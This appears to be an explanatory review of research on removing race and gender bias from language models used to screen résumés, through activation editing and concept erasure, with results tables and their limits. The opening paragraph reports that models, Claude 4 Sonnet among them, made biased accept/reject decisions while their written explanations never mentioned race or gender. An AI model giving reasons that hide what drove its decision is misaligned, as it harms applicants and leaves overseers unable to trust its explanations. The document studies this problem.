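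The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications. Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It noted the same weaknesses in both, including an unpolished format and a career spent in the military, but called the experience transferable only for Williams. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 63 reversals but is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 to 11 points in one direction.

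### What the edit changed

Editing reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in all. Earlier research had found only weak links between bias in a model's activations and bias in its behaviour, but these gaps were measured in the models' decisions. *Aligned but Blind* took the opposite approach to editing and reduced bias by fine-tuning a model to be more aware of race.

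Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with the share of applicants accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
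| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. The change in acceptance rates is more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute it mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, and the edit raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edit seems to have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points, so a company would have to check for this with its own prompts.

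Neither measure shows whether the edited models chose better applicants. The résumés had no true labels, so the experiment can't show whether the edit also removed useful information.

### Group information that survives

Removing one direction can leave much of the group information behind. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. An earlier method had removed the direction between words such as "he" and "she" from the vectors of supposedly neutral words. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters by their vectors matched their original gender associations 92.5% of the time, down from 99.9% before the removal. A non-linear classifier trained on some of the words correctly predicted the original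 associations of 88.9% of the others, down from 98.3%.

That method did not equalize the averages of the two sets of words, so it lacked LEACE's guarantee. But information also survives when the guarantee holds. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of faces. They measured how well classifiers could still recover a trait by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random face with the trait above a random face without it, where 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5. On new faces, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and a small neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

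Non-linear erasure can remove more group information than linear erasure, but it reduces accuracy on other tasks. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that the best earlier methods still let a non-linear classifier identify gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. The paper's own method brought this down to roughly chance level by repeatedly transforming the activations to reduce any statistical dependence on the group. The loss of accuracy varied by model. With DeepSeek's activations, accuracy at identifying professions fell only slightly when the method could use profession labels.

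Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information when erasing gender. They trained one network to turn each activation into a code that contains no information about gender, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the person's gender. If the rebuilding is perfect, the code must contain everything in the activation except gender. On BERT's activations for biographies, a classifier guessed gender correctly only about 56% of the time, close to chance, but still identified the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with the method of Akbari and colleagues was 56% to 61%.

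The proof behind this method assumes that everything else about a person is independent of gender, which is false for professions. Simai and colleagues themselves warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee". Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless its users know in detail how the data were generated.

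Group information that can still be recovered after an edit affects a hiring decision only if the model uses it. The neural network that recovered facial traits was trained to do so on the erased activations, but the later layers of an edited language model have had no such training. This may be why the edit by Karvonen and Marks worked even though it probably left some group information in place. The risk that a system will use the remaining information grows if a company trains anything on the edited activations, as the retrained profession classifier showed.

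### When the group is related to the qualification

Erasure can also conflict with treating equally qualified people alike. After linear erasure, any linear score has the same average in both groups, which is a form of demographic parity. When the groups' base rates differ, a useful score can't also satisfy equalized odds. It must therefore treat equally qualified people differently depending on their group, as He and colleagues proved for linear scores and any yes/no label associated with the group.

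The researchers measured the effect on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Equalizing the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung raised the AUROC to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was then about as easy to recover as it had been after LEACE.

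A non-linear classifier lost little accuracy with either method. A language model's later layers are also non-linear, so it might lose less accuracy than these figures suggest. But a company that wants to equalize averages among equally suitable applicants needs to know who is suitable, as it does for equalized odds.

### Other prompts, groups and models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They looked for a set of directions in the model's activations where copying one applicant's values to another would change the decision as if the applicant's name had changed. For Gemma 2B they used 500 of 2,048 directions. They then replaced each applicant's values along these directions with the average over all applicants.

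The bias score compares decisions for the same qualifications with Asian, Black, Latino and white names, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 50. The edit reduced Gemma's bias from 13.5 to 5.8 in university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Instructions against bias made Gemma's decisions worse. Telling it not to discriminate raised its hiring bias to 20.3, and some other instructions made it reject everybody.

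The directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the applications were reformatted as bulleted lists, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to under 4%. When the application stated the person's race, the edit did no better than averaging the entire activation. Transfer was even weaker in Llama 3.2.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately tested their directions on prompts unlike those used to find the directions. Their better results might be due to larger models, to using one direction per attribute instead of hundreds, or to editing every layer instead of one. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer models yet.

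An edit also covers only the groups whose directions someone has looked for. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black versus white and male versus female. In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, models favoured résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women, and a Black–white direction may not capture that difference. The averages of four ethnic groups can differ along three independent directions. Splitting each group by gender gives eight averages, which can differ along up to seven directions, but separate edits for ethnicity and gender would remove at most four. Black women could still differ from everyone else even if the averages for race and for gender each matched.

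Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, used a different edit for gender, nationality, profession and religion. They searched for words that make a model most confident about a person's group, such as "nurturing" for gender. They traced that confidence to individual numbers entering the model's last layer and set those numbers to a constant. They report less stereotyping with little loss of performance. This method also needs a separate search for each attribute.

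All these edits require access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks found bias in three companies' commercial models but could correct it only in open ones. A company that rents its model would have to persuade the provider to make the edit, or switch to an open model.

They also tested only yes/no decisions. The applicant's gender is never needed for an interview decision, but a reference letter for Kelly uses it in every "she" and "her". Moving the gender projection to the midpoint at every token might make the letter fairer, or it might make the model use the wrong pronouns. A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU would be unlikely to reveal pronoun errors.
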